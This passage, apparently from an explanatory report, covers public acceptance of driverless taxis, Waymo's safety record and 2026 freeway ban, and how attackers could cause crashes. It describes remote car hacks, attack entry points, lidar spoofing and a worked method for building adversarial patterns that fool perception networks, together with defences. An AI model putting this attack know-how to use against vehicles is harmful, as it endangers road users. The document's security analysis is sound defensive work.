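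In IoT World Today's *AAA Survey Finds Drivers Don’t Trust Self-Driving Vehicles*, Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering research, blamed the distrust on "numerous and well-publicized incidents involving current vehicle technologies." That phrase could include crashes with driver assistance. If people don't distinguish driver assistance from self-driving systems, one company's careful error handling cannot protect it from distrust caused by another company's failures.

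More recently, opinion improved despite several publicised failures. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a September survey of 1,164 people, found that 25% of Americans were very or somewhat enthusiastic about driverless cars. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 people, found that 32% were. Between the two surveys, Waymo recalled its software because of how its cars behaved around school buses, its cars stalled across San Francisco in a blackout, and one of them struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The seven-point rise is larger than the margin of error, which is about five points for a difference between surveys of this size. It is some evidence against the claim that visible failures dominate opinion, but it doesn't show that the failures had no effect, since enthusiasm might otherwise have risen further.

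The longer trend was less favourable. The AAA Foundation found that comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell between 2019 and 2025, while comfort with automated trains and subways rose. Its sample included only licensed drivers with some knowledge of vehicle automation, so its results are not directly comparable with YouGov's.

### How much safer must a machine be?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. The researchers compared answers about self-driving cars with answers about human-driven ones. For each type of car, they fitted a curve of the form

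share who accept = a − b·log(risk),

and then compared the risks that equal shares of people would accept. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be tolerable on this measure. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about 100 times lower than the current one. Applied to the roughly 40,000 people who die on US roads each year, the tolerable level would mean 8,000 to 10,000 deaths and the stricter one about 400. Liu, Wang and Vincent (2020) again found that people wanted more than equal safety, in *Self-Driving Vehicles Against Human Drivers*.

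In *How Safe Is Safe Enough? Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Extreme Safety Demands for Self-Driving Cars*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) identified two reasons people demand extreme safety from self-driving cars, based on three studies with 4,566 participants. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer even when it performs as well as a person. The other is that most people believe they drive better than average. Suppose the average driver has 10 crashes over some long distance and a self-driving car has 7. Someone who believes she would have only 6 will think the car is more dangerous than her own driving. These attitudes proved hard to change, and Shariff and colleagues suggest that advocates may be wrong to emphasize safety so much.

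Experiments on blame mostly find that people judge automated cars more harshly than human-driven ones. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people took the difficulty of a situation into account for both humans and machines, but still blamed the automated car more. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied accidents in which one vehicle was not at fault. When that vehicle was automated, people more readily imagined how it could have avoided the accident, and held its maker more liable.

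*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an exception. Participants read about crashes that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control of the car. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. Similarly, after the fatal crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the test operator and not Uber. This pattern may not extend to driverless taxis, which have no driver to share the blame.

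All of these experiments used imagined risks or crashes, and people may be stricter on a questionnaire than when they need a ride. Still, the higher standard appears in enough different study designs that it is probably real.

### Measured crash rates

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) is the best-documented comparison with human drivers, and is Waymo's own study of its first 7.1 million miles without a human driver. It counts Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires companies to file, and estimates the human rate from crash and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo's cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, about 80% fewer than the 2.80 for human-driven cars.

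In a 2025 update covering 56.7 million miles, the team reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The 92% reduction leaves about one twelfth of the human rate, which matches the "twelve times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes that Waymo's safety chief cited to The Robot Report when he announced the school-bus recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company has since put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, but does not describe the method.

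The insurer Swiss Re provides a partial check on Waymo's analysis of its own record, though some of the researchers worked for Waymo. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 9 claims for property damage and 2 for bodily injury, where human drivers would have been expected to have about 78 and 26. The human average includes old cars without modern safety features, but compared with recent models only, Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

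Unreported crashes also complicate the comparison with human drivers. Companies must report even small collisions, but many human drivers never call the police, so researchers raise the human crash rate to compensate. By one federal estimate, police reports miss about 32% of injury crashes. If the human rate of 2.80 includes a correction of that size, removing it would give about 1.9, still three times Waymo's rate.

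Other limits are harder to remove. The early comparisons covered ordinary streets, and Waymo began public freeway rides only in November 2025. The results also cover only Waymo's cars, so they are not evidence that a competitor's cars are equally safe.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the human rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles, and InsideEVs notes that its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Those crashes raise the number of miles needed to show a lower death rate, whether or not the cars were at fault.

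### Why a good average has not settled the matter

An 80% reduction makes a car five times as safe, roughly the level of safety that Liu, Yang and Xu's respondents would tolerate. Yet 71% of Americans remain uncomfortable. Some have probably never heard the figures, and others may not believe what a company reports about its own cars. Pew's published results don't separate these groups. People who think they drive unusually well may accept the figures and still prefer their own driving.

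A crash rate also omits many failures that matter to other people. A car that blocks an ambulance or drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the injury statistics. Because all the cars in a fleet share their software, an average over past miles may barely reflect an error that a recent update introduced.

A person can accept that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on average and still reasonably object when the cars keep repeating a known error.

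### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes began at least seven months before California acted. NHTSA's record of the earlier recall covers April to June, and Rivers uses the later recall documents to describe the autumn incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
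| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs corrected software; freeway driving resumes on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a closure on US Route 101 |
| 11 November | California's freeway ban takes effect |
| 19 November | Waymo files two safety recalls |

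In the May incidents, the cars drove between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo gave two possible causes: the system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June software addressed both and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help. This was sensible error handling, but the incidents resumed within about three months.

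In the week of the ban, another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited this attempt and the three cars on Route 101, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered areas where people were working. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

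Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, and that it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

One of the November recalls concerns the closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. This seems to resemble the detection gaps that make a tracker lose an object. Waymo finished updating that software on 6 November, before filing the recall.

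Reports differ on how many vehicles are involved. Rivers gives 4,488, which is apparently the whole fleet, including both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871. That report probably repeated an old figure, since the same number appears in NHTSA's document for the earlier recall, which covered only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway travel.

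The case supports a narrower version of the argument. A regulator withdrew permission because an error kept recurring after the company had tried to fix it, although none of the closed-lane incidents had injured anyone. Waymo's crash statistics did not prevent the withdrawal. Public opinion had no obvious part in the decision, so acceptance by regulators can depend on different things than acceptance by passengers.

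The case also shows that operators can prevent visible failures without catching errors, by narrowing the operational design domain. A car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, however poorly it perceives cones. This restriction makes the service less useful but needs no runtime monitor. Error handling can itself cause a visible failure, as it did in the San Francisco blackout, when cars stopped to send queries about dark traffic lights to remote staff.

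### Familiarity, price, jobs and candour

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with the idea. In Pew's survey, 40% of them would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. Riding may reduce fear, as a spokesman suggests in AAA Oregon/Idaho's *For Many Americans, Concept of Self-Driving Is Cause for Concern*, or comfortable people may be the first to try it. Of every 100 adults, about 2 have ridden and are that comfortable, while nearly 5 are that comfortable without having ridden. Those 5 are the most likely future customers. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after their first ride.

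Living near the cars may also make people more willing to accept them. InsideEVs reports a survey that asked women whether the safety of the technology concerned them more than harassment or assault by a human driver. In areas that Waymo serves, 56% said yes, compared with 69% elsewhere. But Waymo chose those cities, and their residents may already have been more open to the technology. In an interview in *無人計程車最大風險是駭客* (林, 2026), the transport engineer Kara Kockelman says she expects people to get used to the cars as they got used to lifts without operators, but she calls hacking the biggest risk. An attack that affected many cars at once could quickly reduce public acceptance.

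Kockelman also thinks price will decide whether ordinary people use driverless taxis, because paying a human driver is a large part of the cost of a ride. Early customers, however, paid more. The price-comparison company Obi found that Waymo rides in San Francisco in spring 2025 cost about $20 on average, compared with about $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft. Lower prices would probably attract more passengers, but they would not benefit pedestrians who never use the taxis.

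Some opposition has little to do with safety. In a late 2021 survey of 4,631 adults used by University of California San Diego researchers, about 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs, and nearly half thought the cars could widen the income gap, according to HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars. Here's Why* (2026). The lead author, Behram Wali, told KPBS (2026) that willingness to use the cars was directly tied to these fears. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses are the main worry in Britain. Better error handling cannot resolve this objection and might strengthen it, since more reliable cars could replace drivers sooner.

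A company's honesty seems to matter most to regulators. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian, partly because, the DMV said, the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service the following year. AAA's survey shows no rise in fear of self-driving cars nationally over the same period. Honesty alone does not satisfy regulators, though, since the DMV's stated reasons for the freeway ban concerned how Waymo's cars had behaved, not whether the company had been honest about it.

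## Why can a security breach cause a crash?

A security breach gives someone access to or control over a system without permission. Many breaches of a carmaker's systems only expose data. A breach leads to an injury on the road only if the attacker alters an input, model or command, the car then misperceives the road and makes a wrong manoeuvre, and nothing corrects the mistake in time. Like the chain from fault to error to failure, this sequence can stop at any step.

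### From access to injury

Take the crossing again, with the car travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian 20 metres ahead.

The attacker first needs access, which might come through a flaw in a company server, a mobile network connection, or a misleading sign placed beside the road where the car's cameras will record it. Carmakers can prevent some attacks by removing connections the car does not need.

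The attacker might then add a pattern to the scene to lower the pedestrian's detection score, change the network's weights to lower it in every scene, or forge a message to keep the brakes off. A car can reject software and messages that lack valid proof of their origin, but it can't check the light entering its cameras this way.

An altered input then has to change the car's picture of the road. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, describe this link with three equations:

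y = g(x) + Δy,

x̂ = κ(y),

u = π(x̂).

Here x is the real situation, g turns it into a camera image y, and Δy is a disturbance, which could come from an attacker or dirt on the lens. The network κ estimates the situation as x̂, and the controller π chooses a command u from that estimate, without access to x.

Wang and colleagues propose proving a limit on how far a disturbance below a certain size can shift the estimate, then calculating every state the car could reach within that limit. Suppose the estimated distance to the pedestrian can be wrong by at most 4 metres. A car that needs 14 metres to stop is then safe if it starts braking when the estimate is 18 metres. In 2021 such proofs were far from usable in a real car. The network in the demonstration only had to judge whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the researchers tested the control part of the method separately. An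 attacker may also use a disturbance larger than the proof covers.

A forged command can bypass perception. For example, according to the University of York's *general guidance*, false data sent to the planner that sets the target speed could make a vehicle hit obstacles its lidar had detected.

An error in the car's picture of its surroundings doesn't always lead to a wrong manoeuvre. If the car is already braking for a red light, it will stop before the crossing even if a pedestrian is missing from its list of objects. A checker can also reject a dangerous path, provided the attack has not corrupted the data the checker relies on.

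Finally, the mistake has to last long enough for the car to use up its 6 spare metres, which takes 0.43 seconds. If an attack hides the pedestrian for half a second, the car brakes late and hits her at about 12 km/h. If it hides her for a full second, the impact speed is about 37 km/h. A second sensor, a monitor or an attentive driver can therefore reduce the harm even when the correction comes too late to prevent the collision.

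### Where an attacker can get in

| Entry point | What an attacker could change | What could still break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Signs, markings or objects near the road | A map or another type of sensor that disagrees |
| Sensors | The measurements, for example with false light or radio signals | Other sensors |
| Training data | The examples from which the network learns | Checks on the data and tests before release |
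| Stored model | The weights in the car's computer | A computer that refuses altered weights |
| Updates | The software and weights of many cars | A car that accepts only updates with a valid digital signature |
| Company servers | Customer accounts, routes or orders to the fleet | Limits on what a server can order |
| Remote assistance | The camera pictures, the question or the answer | A car that keeps checking the road itself |
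| Internal network | Messages to the steering, brakes and accelerator | Isolation, message authentication and command limits |

These entry points differ in how many cars an attacker can affect. A misleading sign requires no break-in but affects only the cars that pass it. A company's update system should be much harder to break into, but an attacker who succeeded could alter the whole fleet.

A Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent mistakenly gave it the wrong answer. An attacker who could forge an agent's answer might produce the same result. This risk is easy to overlook because remote staff only give advice.

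A Swedish university study traced more than a third of known software vulnerabilities in connected cars to external apps, websites and cloud services, according to *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026). This figure does not measure crashes, and a vulnerability in an app may reveal only where a car is parked.

### How an attack differs from an accident

An attacker can time a failure for when it is most likely to cause a crash. Suppose a camera fails for one second at a random time each hour, and a pedestrian is in a critical position for ten seconds of that hour. The failure has about a 0.3% chance of overlapping with those ten seconds. An attacker who can switch the camera off at will can wait until a pedestrian is in that position.

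An attacker may also defeat several safeguards at once, which undermines the usual case for redundancy. Suppose a car has two separate channels for detecting pedestrians, and each misses one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. Shared causes, such as thick fog, make double misses more common. If a share β of each channel's misses has a cause that affects both, and p is the rate at which each channel misses, then

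P(both miss) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, this gives 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000. The small shared weakness makes a double miss about 50 times as likely, and almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause.

If an attacker can make each channel miss in 99% of attacks, both miss in about 98%, even if defeating one does not make it easier to defeat the other. A third channel with the same weakness would lower this only to 97%, although it would reduce the risk from independent accidents a thousandfold. If the attacker can affect only one channel, the other still detects the pedestrian 999 times in 1,000. Redundancy therefore helps most when no single act can disable every channel. A camera and a lidar that send their results through the same vulnerable computer do not meet this condition.

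The 98% applies only during an attack. If attackers targeted one pedestrian encounter in a million, they would add about one double miss per million encounters to the 50 that happen by accident. But engineers cannot estimate the rate of attacks the way they estimate wear in a heater, because it depends on attackers' motives and abilities. The rate could jump as soon as someone publishes a working method of attack.

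An attacker can also make up for an unreliable attack by repeating it. If an attack works in one try in 100, someone who tries it on 300 cars has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This assumes that the tries are independent. In a fleet with identical software, they may succeed or fail together, so an attack that works on one car could work on many.

Many runtime monitors check for flickering objects, impossible jumps or disagreement between sensors. An attacker who controls the messages inside the car could also send a smooth, plausible description of an empty road, which would trigger none of those alarms.

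An attacker can also do the opposite and trigger the alarms on purpose. Netkachova and Bloomfield (2016), in *Security-Informed Safety*, observe that many industrial systems stop when something fails, which makes them relatively easy to put out of service. A driverless taxi that stops at every alarm would have the same weakness. The San Francisco blackout showed how much trouble stopped cars can cause even without an attacker.

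### The Jeep

The best-known remote attack on a car took place in 2015. Security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek broke into an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. The Jeep had driver assistance, including adaptive cruise control, but no automated driving system.

Valasek and Miller explain in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) that they chose the car model partly for its simple internal layout. Its radio was connected to both of the internal networks that the car's small computers use to exchange messages, and the steering was not on a separate network. In principle, an attacker who took over the radio could reach every computer that controlled the car's movement.

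Breaking into the radio wasn't enough, because a gateway chip separated it from the car's internal networks. Miller (2019) recounts in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* that he and Valasek could replace the chip's software because the chip did not check the new code. After replacing it, they could send their own messages on those networks.

Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* recounts a test drive, described in Wired, in which the researchers cut the Jeep's transmission and later disabled its brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. Miller writes that after further research, they could control steering and braking at speed. In these attacks, they sent commands to parts that engineers had built to obey electronic commands, rather than deceiving a perception system.

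Driver assistance had helped make this possible. Valasek and Miller had found in earlier cars that automatic parking and lane keeping require the steering to accept commands from the car's internal network. An automated driving system must always be able to send such commands to the steering, brakes and accelerator.

The attack worked only if the vehicle was switched on and, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, the attacker had access to the Sprint mobile network. CERT/CC adds that the vehicles' safety systems would reduce the effects of such an attack but not fully prevent it. Even so, Miller says he could have compromised any one of 1.4 million vehicles from his living room. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after the demonstration, as eWeek reported in *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015).

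### Tesla's Autopilot

Four years later, Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research team, demonstrated attacks on a system that did use neural networks. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes the lab's tests on a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system.

In the most serious result, the team took over the Autopilot computer and steered the car with a wireless gamepad. When the car was parked, they could turn the steering without restriction. After a shift from reverse to drive, when the software apparently treated the car as parking itself, they could steer at around 8 km/h. With adaptive cruise control on, they could steer at high speed. The published tests do not show control of the accelerator or brakes.

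The team got two other results without a break-in. An image on a television in front of the windscreen turned on the wipers, and small stickers at an intersection led the car into the oncoming lane while automatic steering was on. But the team could not find an unobtrusive way to make the car miss real lane markings, and concluded that the car's lane recognition was fairly robust in ordinary conditions.

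Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's replies. Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability behind the steering attack with updates in 2017 and 2018, before it received the report, and that it had never seen a customer affected by any of this research. It dismissed the sticker attack as unrealistic because a driver can always override Autopilot and should be ready to do so. That argument has some merit for driver assistance, although drivers do look away, as the operator in Tempe did. It doesn't apply to a driverless taxi, which has no driver to take over.

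### Two carmakers' servers

In the most recent case, described in *Hacking Two Automakers*, Shah and Curry (2026) found flaws in the login servers of two carmakers, which they do not name at the companies' request. *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an administration page still accepted its default password. The case involved no perception system or modified vehicle.

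The researchers could have opened a session for any customer account on the affected servers. If the customer had a connected car, the session gave the researchers the same functions as the owner's app. They could locate the car, read its data, lock and unlock the doors, and start and stop the engine remotely. They do not report controlling the steering, the brakes or a driving network. They tested the full attack only with US accounts and vehicles. In one test, they unlocked and started a car with its owner present. Both companies fixed the flaw within about two hours of the report.

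Shah (2026), in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world*, describes separate flaws in the Australian systems of one of the companies. An attacker could exploit them to unlock a car, starting from its number plate. Mascellino notes that Shah does not say whether the company has fixed them.

The damage from this kind of breach depends largely on what the server can order a car to do. The two carmakers' apps could start an engine but apparently could not steer. A driverless-taxi company needs more control over its cars. During the San Francisco blackout, for example, Waymo told its cars to pull over. A forged order like that could stop a whole fleet whenever the attacker chose.

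### Has an attack injured anyone?

None of the published accounts of these three cases links a road injury to an attack on a driving network. The researchers used their own vehicles or had permission. Their demonstrations show that a breach can move a car and, in Tesla's case, that altered road markings can mislead a network, but do not estimate how often criminals do either.

The lack of reported injuries is only weak evidence that no attack has caused one. Miller says the Jeep attack was nearly invisible to the driver and left almost no forensic evidence, so investigators might mistake a similar attack for driver error or a mechanical fault. Mascellino says neither of the November 2026 write-ups reports malicious use or indicates whether the researchers checked for it.

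### If a car is not secure, is it safe?

In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argue that "if it's not secure, it's not safe". They say that safety protects the environment from the system, while security protects the system from the environment.

Their argument concerns the safety case, a structured document in which a company argues, with evidence, that its product is safe. The possibility of an attack changes the estimate of how likely a hazard is to occur and lead to an accident, because the original estimate assumed that nobody was trying to cause it. The hazards themselves stay the same, since a car accelerating towards a person is equally dangerous whatever the cause. Bloomfield and colleagues add that security problems are likely to make safety barriers less independent, as in the calculation with two channels.

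An outline safety case for a device such as a medical infusion pump includes the claim that the device a customer receives is equivalent to the one that experts evaluated. For a driverless taxi, evidence from millions of miles of driving applies only if the car still runs the software used for those miles. If someone could have changed the weights unnoticed, the company can't rely on that evidence for this car, even if nobody has changed them.

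Another claim is that the device will remain safe. Engineers normally consider worn parts and changing surroundings when assessing this claim. Bloomfield and colleagues add that attackers become more capable while existing protections grow weaker, which may shorten how long equipment stays fit for use. A car that was well protected when it left the factory may no longer be so ten years later, even if every part still works.

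The British government's security advisers have adopted this view. NPSA's *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider the effects of security.

The slogan goes too far if taken literally. Miller considers a perfectly secure vehicle impossible, so by that standard no car could be safe. Many breaches also endanger nobody. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves accept that some issues concern security alone, and Netkachova and Bloomfield note that cyberattacks more often lead to financial loss, loss of privacy or damage to reputation than to physical damage. The Australian flaws exposed customers' names and phone numbers, which is serious for those customers but does not affect how a car drives.

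Some claims about hacking are also exaggerated. Netkachova and Bloomfield cite a claim, made in a 2013 presentation, that someone could hijack an aeroplane with an Android phone. The demonstration used a flight simulator, and they argue that the attack would not have worked on certified flight systems. Similarly, an attack on a car that succeeds in a simulator or on one old version of the software may fail on the road.

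The most convincing version of the thesis is that a company has not shown its car is safe, even with a good crash record, if it has not examined how attackers could gain access to the steering. How much security is enough depends on what an attacker could do with a given breach.

### When stolen information prepares an attack

It is hard to say whether the theft of a neural network is only a data breach or also a danger. Copying the weights breaches confidentiality, which requires that people read information only with permission. It doesn't breach integrity, because the thief alters nothing and every car drives as before.

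Bloomfield and colleagues warn, however, that an attacker can use leaked product details to prepare or escalate an attack. An attacker with a copy of a perception network could test altered images on an ordinary computer. At ten images a second, they could test 36,000 an hour without using a car or risking an operator noticing. They would then need to try only the most promising images on a real road.

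Keen Security Lab had a similar advantage. The team controlled the Autopilot computer, so it could feed altered images directly to the lane-recognition network and read the results before placing anything on the ground. Even with this access, only some digital changes made the network miss a lane line. Weaker ones had almost no effect, and the patches that worked on a real road were so conspicuous that the team expected a driver to notice them. Stealing a model makes later attacks easier to develop, but the company may have time to respond before anyone uses one. An update can change the network and make the stolen copy less useful.

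### Isolation

Isolation keeps a breach in one part of the car from spreading to others. A passenger's music app doesn't need to send messages to the brakes, so engineers can put the two on separate networks and allow only a few necessary messages through a gateway.

Attackers can then target the gateway itself. The Jeep had a gateway, and Miller reports that a later attack on a Tesla Model S also got past one by reprogramming it. Tesla responded by adding code signing, which makes a computer reject new software unless it has a valid digital signature from the manufacturer. Miller doubts that he and Valasek would have continued beyond the radio if the Jeep's gateway had used code signing.

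On a single computer, the operating system keeps programs isolated from one another. ACM SIGBED's *no safety without cyber security* (2020) points out that an attacker who controls the operating system can bypass this isolation, so the operating system must be at least as trustworthy as the critical programs it protects. The post recommends seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. Such a proof can support strong isolation, but it does not make the perception network running on seL4 more accurate.

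A driverless taxi cannot be completely isolated, because it needs updates, directions to its next passenger and a link to remote staff. The company can still restrict what each connection does. For instance, the link that staff use to answer a question about a school bus should not be able to change the neural network's weights.

### Message authentication

Message authentication lets a computer check who sent a command. The simplest protection for a message is a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the contents so that the receiver can detect accidental damage. It does not stop forgery, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate the right checksum for a false message. A message authentication code adds a secret key:

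t = F(k, m, c),

where m is the message, k is a key that the sender and receiver share, and c is a counter that increases with every message. The receiver calculates t again and rejects the message if the result differs. The counter prevents an attacker from recording a genuine command and sending it again later. If t is 32 bits long, a forger without the key has one chance in about 4.3 billion of guessing it.

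The check must also be fast. A delay of 10 milliseconds adds 14 centimetres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h, which is tolerable, but a much longer delay would not be. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that security measures can conflict with the reliability and availability that safety requires. For example, if a computer lost its key through an ordinary fault, the brakes might reject a genuine emergency command.

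Authentication has a more basic limit, because the receiver can verify where a command came from but not whether an attacker controls the sender. In the Tesla tests, Keen Security Lab had taken over the computer that normally sends the steering commands. In a car with message authentication, that computer would hold the key, so its false commands would carry valid codes.

### Command limits and detection

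The steering and brakes can therefore apply limits of their own, whoever sends the command. A steering unit might refuse any angle that would push the car sideways too fast for its current speed. If a false command produces a constant sideways acceleration a, the car moves

d = ½·a·t²

to the side in time t. With a limit of 3 m/s², it moves 3.4 metres in 1.5 seconds, nearly the width of a motorway lane. With a limit of 1 m/s², it moves 1.1 metres in the same time, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react still has a chance to correct it.

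The stricter limit would also prevent the car from swerving around a child. Braking is harder to limit because a car must be able to brake fully at any time, yet a needless emergency stop in the middle of a junction can also be dangerous, according to the University of York's guidance. Limits on commands reduce the harm an attacker can do in the first second or two, but something else must then detect the attack.

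Miller and Valasek attacked the Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its computers tens of times, but it never reported a problem to Chrysler or took any significant defensive action. Miller recommends that cars detect unusual activity, warn the driver and switch off the features that are easiest to manipulate.

A compromised driverless taxi has to reach a minimal risk condition using parts that the attacker does not control, because it has no driver to warn and cannot switch off its steering at 100 km/h. A backup controller that takes instructions from the compromised computer, or accepts new software through the same gateway, could fail along with the main system.

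## Can an attacker cause harm through what the car sees?

An attacker can mislead a car without breaking into it, because its cameras record whatever is in front of them. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a neural network misread it, such as a stop sign with a printed pattern on it. Researchers have fooled many perception networks this way. The danger on the road is less clear, because the error has to carry through the tracker, the planner and the controls before it affects how the car drives.

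### How a faint pattern fools a network

Take a network with only two inputs, the brightness of two pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports a stop sign when the score

z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.7

is above zero. If x₁ is 0.60 and x₂ is 0.50, the score is 2.4 − 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.2, so the network reports the sign. Now let an attacker change each pixel by at most 0.05. The best choice is to darken the first pixel, which has a positive weight, and brighten the second, which has a negative one. Both become 0.55, the score falls to 2.2 − 1.65 − 0.7 = −0.15, and the network no longer reports a sign. Darkening both pixels by 0.05 would have lowered the score by only 0.05.

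The effect grows with the number of inputs. Suppose an image has 100,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, and the attacker changes each input by 0.03. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score shifts by 0.03 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 3. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.01. A network can therefore process a grainy image correctly and still fail on an attacker's pattern that changes each input by no more than the grain does.

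For a real network, the attacker solves the problem

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changed by more than ε,

where x is the image, δ is the change, f is the network, y is the right answer and L is the loss. The attacker uses the same calculus as training, but to raise the loss by adjusting the image, with the weights left as they are. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, describe the simplest method, a single step of δ = ε·sign(∂L/∂x), which is what the attacker did to the two pixels. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps.

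This calculation requires the network's weights. An attacker without them can design the pattern on a similar network and hope it also fools the target, an effect researchers call transfer. A printed pattern must also work at many distances and angles and in changing light, so its designers optimise it over many randomly altered copies of the image. This usually makes the pattern much more conspicuous than a faint digital change, though that matters less for a driverless taxi, which has no driver to notice it.

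### What an attacker can make the car perceive

An attacker can keep the car from braking by hiding a real object from it, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign. A false object can make the car brake unnecessarily, and a false speed limit can make it drive too fast or too slowly.

An attacker can also change the car's path without adding or removing any object. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an experiment in which patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could have reacted. *Beyond Crash* (2026) considers an attack that leads the car to a destination of the attacker's choice while it appears to drive normally.

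An attacker can cause a crash just by slowing the car's perception, since a half-second delay adds 7 metres to the stopping distance at 50 km/h. Many detectors propose several boxes for each object and then compare the boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. A hundred boxes form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. A pattern that produces many false boxes could therefore delay every step after detection.

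A printed pattern is cheap and affects every passing car with a vulnerable network, but it stays in place for the police to find. Projected light can vanish after a second, leaving less evidence, but it must be bright enough to show up in daylight.

Attacking lidar requires different methods because lidar measures distance by timing its own light. A pulse that returns after 133 nanoseconds indicates an object 20 metres away. An attacker can create a false point by sending light that the sensor registers as its own returning pulse, or mask a genuine return with strong interfering light. Creating a convincing phantom car takes far more precision than putting up a poster, because it requires many points that stay consistent from frame to frame, and a timing error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 centimetres.

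### Does the car run the stop sign?

The best-known adversarial examples are stop signs with printed stickers from 2018. The attack, called RP2, made a network miss the sign in about 63.5% of images taken from up to 9 metres away. A year later, Morgulis and colleagues drove a production car past printed speed-limit signs and fooled its sign recognition without knowing how its network worked. These results established that adversarial examples work in the physical world. However, both studies tested only sign recognition, on networks that are now old, and neither showed a car driving dangerously.

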